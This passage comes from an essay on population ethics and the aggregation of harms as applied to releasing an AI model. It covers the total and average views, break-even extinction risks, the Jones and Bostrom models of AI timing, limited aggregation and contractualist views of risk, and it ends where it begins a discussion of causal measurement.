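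Deaths do not change the divisor in average welfare, because someone who dies in a disaster has a shorter life but still belongs to the set of people who ever live. An analyst who averaged only over survivors would count killing unhappy people as an improvement.

Averages mislead when the group being averaged changes. Suppose the developer cuts its price and 100 million more people start using the model. The original 100 million users still gain $300 each, and the new ones gain $100 each. The total gain to users rises from $30 billion to $40 billion, but the average gain per user falls from $300 to $200, even though nobody has lost anything. If the analyst averages over the same 200 million people both times, the average rises from $150 to $200. A company that judged its releases by the average benefit per user could decide not to serve poorer customers. The average view avoids this mistake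 because it divides by everyone who ever lives, whether or not they use the model.

The two views conflict only when a release changes how many people ever exist, the most extreme case being extinction. If AI companions led couples to have a million fewer children, and those children would have had good but slightly below-average lives, the release would lower total welfare and raise average welfare.

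### Harsanyi, Parfit and the size of the population

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments that utilitarians still rely on. In 1953 he imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chose. If she is rational, she will pick the society with the highest average welfare, because that gives her the highest expected welfare. His 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, obey the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

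Critics such as Amartya Sen replied that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, which may not measure how well their lives go. Both arguments assume a fixed population, so they leave open how to compare populations of different sizes. For example, one society might have 8 billion people at welfare 10 and another 16 billion at welfare 8. If Harsanyi's chooser is certain to exist in either society, she prefers the first, by 10 to 8, which is the average view's ranking. If she could instead be any of 16 billion possible people, and never existing counts as zero, the first society gives her a 50% chance of welfare 10, for an expected welfare of 5. She then prefers the second, where she is certain of 8, which is the total view's ranking.

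The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that enough extra people could make up for any loss in quality of life. Eight billion people at welfare 10 have a total welfare of 80 billion. A trillion people at welfare 0.1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion, so on the total view their world is better. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, arguing that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a trillion people.

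Parfit's mere addition paradox shows why it is difficult to reject the repugnant conclusion without also rejecting other claims that seem true. The first step adds 8 billion people at welfare 4 to a population of 8 billion at welfare 10, without affecting the original population. The added lives are good, so this seems no worse. The second step moves all 16 billion people to welfare 8. This raises the total from 112 billion to 128 billion and removes the inequality, which seems better. So 16 billion people at 8 should be at least as good as 8 billion at 10. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

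Someone who holds the average view can reject the first step, because adding the second group lowers the average from 10 to 7. But this means objecting to the addition of people who have good lives and harm no one. The average view can also imply that it is better to create people in agony than a larger number of people whose lives are worth living. If 8 billion people are at welfare 10, adding a billion people at welfare 5 lowers the average to 9.4, while adding 100 million people at welfare −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to 9.8.

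The average view also makes present choices depend on lives those choices cannot affect. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, whether a couple should have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If the Egyptians were happy enough, the child would lower the average.

### The present-people view and the non-identity problem

On the present-people view, only the welfare of people who already exist counts. The usual argument for it is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A person who is never born has missed nothing, so their not being born is worse for nobody.

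The same reasoning seems to make it no worse to create someone whose life will be nothing but pain. Most people who like the argument think that would be wrong, so they need a separate reason to count future misery but not future happiness. The present-people view also leaves out people who will exist whatever anyone decides. If criminals use an open-weight model to poison a city in 2150, nearly all the victims will have been born after the release, so the view gives their deaths no weight.

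One could widen the view to include everyone who will exist whether or not the model is released, but this leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on when their parents conceived them. A model that 100 million people use every week changes when they work, travel and meet, so after several generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the release. Suppose the release leaves people in 2200 at welfare 6, and without it the same number of different people would have lived at welfare 10. The people at 6 would never have lived without the release, so if harm requires making a particular person worse off, the release does not harm them. On the total and average views the release is still worse, because it does not matter who has the welfare.

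*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that, when all else is equal, we are required to create people who would enjoy good lives. This conflicts with every view on which creating happy people is morally neutral. A defender of such a view can reply that there is no answer to what would be best for merely possible people, that we don't need one, and that it is reasonable to care first about people who exist. But this reply gives little guidance when the choice is between two different sets of future people, and most long-lasting effects of a release involve a choice of this kind.

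### A release that could cause extinction

Suppose 8 billion people live now and 80 billion will live later, all at welfare 10 if the model is not released. With probability *p*, a release would lower present people's welfare to 5 and there would be no later people. Otherwise, it would raise present people's welfare to 11 and leave later people's at 10, which already includes the benefit of the technology because they would get it even without the release.

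| Outcome | Present people | Later people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | 10 | 880 billion | 10 |
| Release goes well | 11 | 10 | 888 billion | 10.09 |
| Release causes extinction | 5 | none | 40 billion | 5 |

The break-even probability is the gain from a successful release divided by the gap between success and extinction.

- On the total view, it is 8 ÷ 848, or about 0.9%.
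- On the average view, it is 0.09 ÷ 5.09, or about 1.8%.
- On the present-people view, it is 1 ÷ 6, or about 16.7%.

So on the present-people view, a developer who expects a 5% chance of extinction should release the model, but on the other two views the developer should hold it back.

The average view supports caution here only because the last generation before extinction has worse lives than average. Suppose the release instead made everyone infertile and left present people with a welfare of 11. The average over everyone would then be 11, the highest figure so far, so on the average view, ending humanity would be the best of these outcomes.

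The 1.8% figure also excludes people who have already died. Including 100 billion of them changes the break-even probability to about 1.2% if their lives were at welfare 2, or about 10.3% if they were at welfare 10. A developer who applied the average view would therefore need to know how well people lived in the past before deciding whether to release a model.

### Delaying a benefit and losing it for ever

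The total view's figure of 0.9% depends on the assumption that later people get the technology anyway. Under that assumption, release only brings the benefit forward, and holding the model back harms only the 8 billion people who go without it. Extinction would end those 8 billion lives and also prevent the lives of all 80 billion later people.

If this release is the only chance to get the technology, withholding it deprives everyone who will ever live of the benefits. A successful release then raises later people's welfare to 11 as well, for a total of 968 billion. The break-even probability rises to 88 ÷ 928, or about 9.5%, on the total view and to 16.7% on the average view. The present-people figure stays at 16.7% because it already excluded later people.

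The gap widens as the future gets longer. With 8 trillion later people instead of 80 billion, the total view's break-even probability falls to about 0.01% if waiting only delays the benefit. If waiting loses the benefit permanently, the probability hardly changes, at about 9.1%, because a longer future increases both the value of the technology and the harm of extinction. People who agree about population ethics can therefore disagree widely about a release if only one of them expects another chance to get the benefit.

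A developer that delays releasing an ordinary frontier model will nearly always have another chance. It can release the model next year or release a safer successor. The choice would be now or never only if waiting permanently closed off the technology, for example because of a ban that nobody could later repeal.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He adds up the discounted welfare of present and future people and treats AI as something a society either uses or gives up. His answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer (the elasticity of marginal utility).

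Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

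With logarithmic welfare (an elasticity of 1), the value of life rises slowly with wealth, so society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but running a one-in-three risk of extinction. With an elasticity of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic welfare, because it should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption, and a year of life is already worth more than that. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

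These differences do not depend on whether future people count. In the simpler model, population size and the discount rate both cancel out because every future person stands to gain from the growth and to lose from extinction.

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

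| Elasticity | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the 1.4 that US regulators used in their 2023 guidance, Jones's formula gives about 12% for the first column.

The figures for infinite consumption are low because welfare in Jones's model has an upper limit. With an elasticity of 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's US average. Welfare is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Infinite wealth is thus worth a one-in-seven risk of extinction, about 14%, if the economy would otherwise never grow. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. As the discount rate falls towards zero, so does the acceptable risk,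 because AI then only brings forward gains that people would have had later.

Longer lives work differently because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. When Jones puts more weight on the future and assumes that AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption rises above 90%, even with an elasticity of 3. This result does come from counting future people, because every later generation would live longer and the total view adds up all of those years. In Jones's simpler version, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. Total welfare doubles if humanity survives, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount future welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. The total view can therefore support a reckless gamble if the benefit lasts forever and nobody can get it in any other way.

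### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who exist now. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching increases life expectancy when

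(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any extinction risk *p* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Most of that 97% comes from the assumed lifespan, not from the present-people view. Suppose the same number of people are born each year forever, and each would live 1,400 years with superintelligence and 73 without it. By the reasoning in Jones's example of doubled lifespans, the total view would then support a launch at any risk below about 95%.

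Counting only present people makes a much bigger difference to the timing. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *m₀* is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it falls to 18.6%. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk of extinction by about two percentage points, but a living person has about the same chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

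On the total view, someone who dies while waiting loses just as much, but others will be born who can benefit later. If the future is very long, the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay matters most. On this basis, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates that the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve humanity's chances by no more than other dangers would reduce them. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, then with the same 20% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more.

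Curvature matters less in Bostrom's models than in Jones's. Bostrom applies it to years of life instead of consumption, and he uses a mild value, 0.26, from studies of how people value their health. With that value, a doubled lifespan is worth about 1.67 times as much as a normal one, so people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. One version of the model discounts the future by 3% a year and makes life twice as good after a launch. If the initial risk in that version is 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, curvature lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

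Bostrom concludes that for many settings it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to want an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

In 2003, Bostrom had instead argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Some people who favor faster AI development reject that argument. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to treating AI as a special case that needs a different framework from housing policy, medicine or war. But people can disagree with Bostrom's later conclusion without giving the distant future overwhelming weight.

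A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested this by rerunning the basic timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the optimal delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in the original table becomes at least four years. The extra waiting achieves nothing if safety work makes no progress.

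Other critics deny that the model captures what present people want. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that a count of healthy years omits ordinary people's wishes that their children have happy lives and that the world not end. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favors a later launch, but concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. His reply answers the point about relatives but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

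Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about themselves, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, because even a modest concern for the future is enough to change the delay by a decade in the rerun of the timing model.

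Jones acknowledges a related limit in his own models, which treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. On the total view they are right, because if 10% of the population dies, the survivors can still have descendants.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to risk the operation, while a developer who launched superintelligence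 would impose the risk on everyone.

Several commenters asked why longer lives should depend on superintelligence, when narrower AI tools or ordinary medical research might also slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify delaying superintelligence longer. In his example, age-related decline is expected to slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does today.

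## Very small harms to very many people

The total view, the average view and a cost-benefit table all add up welfare across people. In the example release, a loss of $10 for each of two billion people adds up to $20 billion. Part of that loss is the time people spend checking whether messages are genuine. Suppose each person spends ten minutes a year on this. Together they lose 20 billion minutes, or about 38,000 years, which is the length of 476 lives of 80 years.

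Someone might conclude that the lost time is as bad as the loss of 476 lives. The argument needs four premises:

1. Losing ten minutes in a year is a harm, even to a person who hardly notices.
2. The release causes the loss, even if it only adds a little to a problem that already existed.
3. Spending ten minutes checking messages is as bad as having a life that is ten minutes shorter.
4. Losses to different people add up, so enough small ones are as bad as a large one.

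### Trading minutes for lives

Converting time spent checking messages into lives lost is rough at best. People are still alive while they check a message, and if those minutes are half as good as the ones they replace, the total falls to 238 lives. But people lose those minutes while they are awake, and the calculation counts sleep as part of a life. Counting only 16 waking hours a day raises the original total to 713 lives. The result also depends on the age of the dead. If each of them would have lived 40 more years, the loss of 38,000 years is equivalent to 951 deaths.

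People's own choices give some support to a rate of this kind. For someone with 40 years left, ten minutes is about one part in 2.1 million of what remains, so at this rate a one-in-2.1-million risk of death would be worth taking to save ten minutes. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. Someone who drives to a shop to save ten minutes accepts a risk of about that size. If one in ten million were the most that anyone would accept, the two billion people's lost time would be as bad as 200 deaths instead of 951. These figures are far apart, but on either one the loss is serious if the other premises are true.

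### Harms too small to notice

An imperceptible harm leaves a person worse off by too little for them to notice. For example, someone who loses ten minutes a year at 1.6 seconds a day will probably never know. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that ignoring such harms is a mistake when they fall on very many people.

In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought they were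 plainly still acting wrongly.

Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each might do a tiny, unfelt harm to a thousand people, or the wrong might lie in what they all do together. He later gave up the second explanation. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that he had been mistaken and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of a group's acts. If he was right, the tiny harms alone have to explain why each torturer acts wrongly.

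Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the question about two real disasters, the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides those who died or fell ill, many people allegedly suffered slight, painless harm that they could not perceive.

If welfare is only a matter of how life feels, an unfelt increase in pain seems to be no increase. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, accepts this about pain, but denies that a series of unfelt steps can lead from comfort to agony. He imagines one victim who is wired to a machine with a thousand switches and asked at each stage whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If every stage feels exactly the same as the one before, he must still say no when all thousand are on. But by then he is in agony and says yes, so at least one switch changes how he feels. The change may be very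 slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort 11 times in a hundred instead of 10.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, gives a similar answer to Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man who tortures himself for money. The man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He never feels a difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up, but at 1,000 he would gladly return all $10 million to get back to 0. Norcross points out that the man screams at 1,000 but not at 0, so some steps must change his condition. The man could also compare each setting with 0 rather than the previous one. Similarly, software users may not notice the slowdown from any single update, but would notice the difference at once if they went back to the version from five years ago.

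Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that the victim's answer to whether he is in pain might change at some point even if his pain doesn't, because "in pain" has no sharp boundary and he has to start saying yes somewhere. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further, arguing that there may be no fact about whether one more contribution helps cause a harm. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues instead that people misdescribe these cases. On its account, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

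A small loss of time is easier to establish than a small pain, because a clock can record 1.6 seconds whether or not anyone notices. There is no comparable way to measure a slow loss of trust in what people read. Anyone who claims that a release does this kind of harm has to explain what the harm consists of and how to measure it.

### Small additions to a large harm

A release may only add to a harm that already exists. Its effect then depends on how much harm there would have been without it, which depends partly on what other developers would have done. Dividing the total harm among the contributors gives wrong answers. Kagan, drawing on Parfit, imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one other person, even though the other four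 would still save all 25. Similarly, a developer with a tenth of the market does not necessarily cause a tenth of all AI fraud.

Some additions are so small that they seem to make no difference. Kagan answers with the expected-difference argument, which holds that a small chance of causing a large harm can be as bad as a small harm that is certain.

He illustrates it with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken on a given day, the butcher orders two more crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of the customers had stayed at home. If 75 people buy one, he orders three crates, and every customer made a difference, because 74 sales would have led to only two. A customer who has no idea how many others will come has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the fate of 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. More generally, if *n*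 people's acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, each act has an expected value of

(*g* − *B*) ÷ *n*

which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

The same calculation works for fraud. Suppose a bank adds a ten-minute identity check for its million customers each time the yearly number of voice-cloning frauds passes another multiple of 1,000. One more fraud has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a check that would take customers 10 million minutes in total. In expectation, it uses up 10,000 minutes of customers' time, or about a week, in addition to whatever the victim loses.

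In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) denies that this reasoning works in general. Supply chains contain slack that absorbs small changes, and someone who knows this may have good reason to think that the next threshold is far away. If the bank usually sees about 1,400 frauds a year, and the number rarely varies by more than 200, one more fraud will almost certainly not add a check. The expected loss is then far below the average of 10,000 minutes. Kagan grants that a customer who knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken would do no harm by buying the 67th. Norcross argues that later attacks don't refute his and Kagan's calculations, and that even quite different figures could leave the practical conclusion unchanged.

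This dispute is about one shopper among thousands, but a developer releasing a frontier model is more like a whole city deciding at once whether to buy chicken. If the release adds 50,000 frauds a year, the bank will pass 50 thresholds, which is more than any ordinary amount of slack can absorb. Budolfson's objection matters more for a single user wondering whether one more subscription does any harm.

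### Adding losses across people

Suppose the release takes ten minutes from each of two billion people. The total is about 38,000 years, but no one person loses more than ten minutes. The philosopher John Taurek made a similar point in 1977 about a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, because no one suffers five deaths and so, he argued, the five can't claim to stand to lose more than the one. Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate ethics* that giving each person equal weight means saving the larger number, since each additional life is a further claim of the same importance.

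Most people side with Parfit when the losses are equal, but many hesitate when they are very unequal. In an example by T. M. Scanlon, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The match has an hour left, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He defends contractualism, the view that an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. To justify leaving Jones there, a viewer would have to tell him that fifteen minutes of football matter more than his hour of agony, and the viewer couldn't add other viewers' losses to their own.

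Each viewer's loss is about as large as the one in the ten-minute argument. If Scanlon is right, no number of people checking messages could outweigh one person's agony, let alone 476 deaths.

Norcross argues that this position is much harder to defend than it looks. Most people agree that enough mild headaches would be worse than one sprained ankle, and that enough sprained ankles would be worse than one broken ankle. Similar comparisons can continue through increasingly severe injuries, until some large number of mutilations is worse than one death. If each of these judgments is true and "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

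To avoid the conclusion, one has to reject a comparison somewhere in the chain or deny that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next. Rejecting the comparison at death means holding that one person's death is worse than everyone in the universe suffering severe mutilation. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about this seriously can believe it.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One possible gap is that a chain of ever milder harms might never reach headaches, just as the sequence 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on never reaches 1. But someone who accepts each step in a short list of actual injuries that ends with a headache can't use this gap to avoid the argument's conclusion.

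### Adding only comparable claims

Limited aggregation, a middle position, allows enough smaller harms to outweigh a larger one only if each smaller harm is serious enough by comparison. Frances Kamm developed the idea that a minor complaint such as a sore throat should be irrelevant when lives are at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule. Each person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to lose and, as *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the rule, the worse off they already are. We ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, then satisfy the greatest sum of the remaining claims.

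On this rule, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can come before saving one life, but curing headaches cannot. The ten-minute argument then fails because some losses cannot be added together to outweigh others. A poor person's claim to ten minutes may be stronger than a rich person's, but neither is nearly as strong as a claim to go on living. Mann (2026) defends a version of this rule as a way to make these judgments coherent.

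Critics doubt that it can. Suppose one person will die, a million will have broken legs and ten billion will have mild headaches. Suppose also that the broken legs outweigh one or two deaths, that the headaches outweigh the broken legs, and that headaches are irrelevant to a death. A rescuer who can help either the people with broken legs or the people with headaches should cure the headaches. If she also has the option of saving the dying person, the headaches no longer count, and she should treat the broken legs. So the option of saving someone she won't save changes which of the other two groups she should help.

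Joe Horton raised a related problem, which he called a fatal dilemma. The rescuer has just chosen to prevent ten billion headaches rather than a million broken legs. Then one man who will otherwise die at 70 joins the group with broken legs, and two women who will otherwise die at 20 join the group with headaches. The women have more to lose than the man, so the group with headaches has gained the stronger support. But its headaches no longer count, because they now compete with the man's death, while the broken legs still do. Limited aggregation therefore tells the rescuer to switch to the group with broken legs. In versions that avoid this result, combining two groups that each deserved help can produce a group that doesn't.

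Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, argues that Horton's problem is neither fatal nor a real dilemma. Horton has also argued that limited aggregation fails when people make several decisions in a row. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choosing over time, and that we should give up those principles rather than limited aggregation.

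Repeated choices are a serious difficulty for a developer or regulator who treats very small harms as irrelevant when a life is at stake. Suppose a regulator considers a thousand measures, each of which saves the life of one known person and takes ten minutes from each of two billion people. Every measure passes, because ten minutes is irrelevant to a life. By the end, the measures have saved a thousand people, and everyone has lost about a week. Before the regulator began, each person had a one-in-two-million chance of being among those saved, which is worth about ten minutes of life to someone with 40 years left. Everyone gave up a week for that chance, so at the start everyone would have had reason to vote against the whole series.

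### Certain deaths and small risks of death

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk rather than a long chain of injuries to argue that one death is better than five million people each having a headache for a day. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. Running that risk is in turn better than all of them having the headache, since a sensible person would take the risk to avoid it. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has reason to ask whether small risks to many people are comparable with certain death for a few.

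Each row of this table has 1,000 expected deaths.

| Situation | Risk to each person | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand known people will die | Certain death for each of the thousand | 1,000 deaths |
| A billion people run separate risks | One in a million | About 1,000 deaths |
| A billion people share one risk | One in a million | No deaths, but a small chance that all die |

A utilitarian who goes by expected deaths treats the three cases as equally bad. Contractualists disagree about how to compare them. On the ex ante view, we look at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so nobody in the second or third row can complain of more than a one-in-a-million risk. On the ex post view, we look at the people who will die, even if nobody can name them yet, so the separate risks are like the thousand known deaths.

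Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about a virus that will kill a million children. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the choice:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely and does nothing for 1,000 children whom the doctors can already identify.

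If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 9.99, against 8 for Vaccine 1. A doctor who cared about only one child would choose Vaccine 2, whichever child it was, so Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1. He prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because the identified children could object that Vaccine 3 gives them no chance of surviving. On the ex post view, Vaccine 2 is also unacceptable, because about a thousand children will die if it is used and each of those deaths is worse than a paralysed leg.

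Frick's reasoning would support releasing a model that gave each of a billion users $300 of benefit and a one-in-a-million risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs each user $10, so each can expect to gain $290. This reasoning does not justify imposing the same risk on people who never use the model.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what people know. Suppose doctors have tested all million children and found 1,000 for whom a vaccine will fail, but a computer breakdown has destroyed the names. Each child again has a 99.9% chance that the vaccine will work, so Frick's view permits a vaccine that it would have forbidden before the names were lost. Likewise, if a developer discovered which patients its medical model will fail and then lost the list, Frick's view would make the release easier to justify. Frick can say that no one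 must spend more than a reasonable amount to find out who is at risk. This excuses a developer that never ran a very expensive test, but it hardly explains why losing the results should make the release more acceptable.

Francis objects that the ex ante view gives far too much priority to known victims. It implies that we should save Ted, a Californian facing certain death, instead of 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers, because each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk. Frick answers that individuals' claims of this sort are only part of morality, and that we also have reason to make people's lives go better, which favours saving the 800. Francis replies that this other part of morality would need its own explanation of why lives add up but headaches don't, which is the problem limited aggregation was meant to solve.

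Francis proposes an alternative in which a small risk of death counts against certain death, because the person might lose everything, but doesn't make other people's minor claims irrelevant. If it did, it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin. Suppose we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. The standard ex ante view favours saving the Texans, as do many ex post views. Francis favours the New Yorkers, because 800 expected deaths outweigh 100. The disaster in the example release has the same probability, and on this proposal it counts in full even though it will almost certainly never happen.

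The proposal won't satisfy anyone who wants to dismiss the ten-minute argument altogether, because it lets minor harms to enough people outweigh deaths when nobody can tell who will die. Horton finds it bizarre to give absolute priority to saving a known person over preventing trivial harms, but then let trivial harms outweigh the death of someone unknown. Francis answers that a person certain to die without help has a powerful complaint, and that nobody has one when the risk is spread thinly over millions.

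### Small conveniences

Francis supports this answer with the example of seat-back screens on planes. Airlines and their suppliers spend between $3 billion and $10 billion a year on in-flight entertainment, or 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, making the screens kills between 100 and 330 people a year. No one is certain to die without a film, but few people think airlines are obviously obliged to remove the screens. Norcross makes the same point about speed limits. A higher limit saves many drivers a little time and kills a few people, but it is reasonable to think that raising the limit is sometimes an improvement.

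Much of the benefit of the example release is also made up of small gains to many people. For a user who earns $25 an hour, $300 is worth 12 hours a year, or about two minutes a day. If all 100 million users gain 12 hours, they save 1.2 billion hours, which is the length of 1,712 lives of 80 years. Adding up everyone's minutes gives a gain of 1,712 lives and a loss of 476, and anyone who refuses to add them has to leave out both figures.

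Whether this refusal favours release depends on who else the release affects. Suppose the model would save one particular child by identifying a disease her doctors have missed, and its only other effect would be to take ten minutes from each of two billion people. Adding everything up counts against release, because the lost minutes amount to 476 lives and only one is saved. Limited aggregation favours release, because ten minutes is too small a loss to count against the child's life. Now suppose instead that the release would give 100 million users 12 hours each and kill one known person. Adding everything up favours release, while limited aggregation favours keeping the model internal.

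If no lives are at stake, a strict refusal to add up different people's claims gives a stranger result. The strongest single claim belongs to a user who would gain 12 hours, so the release would be right even if she were the only user and two billion people each lost ten minutes. Limited aggregation can avoid this if ten minutes counts as relevant to 12 hours, which is 72 times as long. One test of relevance that Francis mentions is whether it would be disrespectful to raise the smaller claim against the larger one. Complaining about ten minutes would be disrespectful to someone who is dying, but not to someone who wants to save 12 hours on her paperwork.

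## Measuring spread-out effects and tracing them to a release

The example assumes the model is worth $300 to each user and costs everyone $10. After a real release, an analyst would have to estimate such figures from surveys, crime reports and payrolls, and then show that the release caused the changes she found.

### What a causal claim needs

To show that a release caused a social change, an analyst needs a measurable outcome and an estimate of what would have happened without the release. The estimate usually comes from a comparison group of people the release did not reach.

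The claim that "people trust each other less" is too vague to test. The average amount adults lose to fraud each year is a better measure, though it can mislead. If banks make fraud easier to report, recorded losses rise even when criminals steal no more than before.

A rise in fraud after the release proves little, because fraud may have been rising anyway. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Suppose the developer launches the example model in one country but not in its neighbour. The average cost of fraud and checking then rises by $14 a person in the first country and $4 in the neighbour, so the estimated effect is $10 a person. This estimate is correct if costs would have risen equally in both countries without the release. Nobody can observe that, so analysts check whether costs in the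 two countries moved together in earlier years.

The method fails when the release also affects the comparison group. For example, criminals in the first country might use the model to call people in the second.

| Calls across the border | Rise with the model | Rise without the model | Estimated effect |
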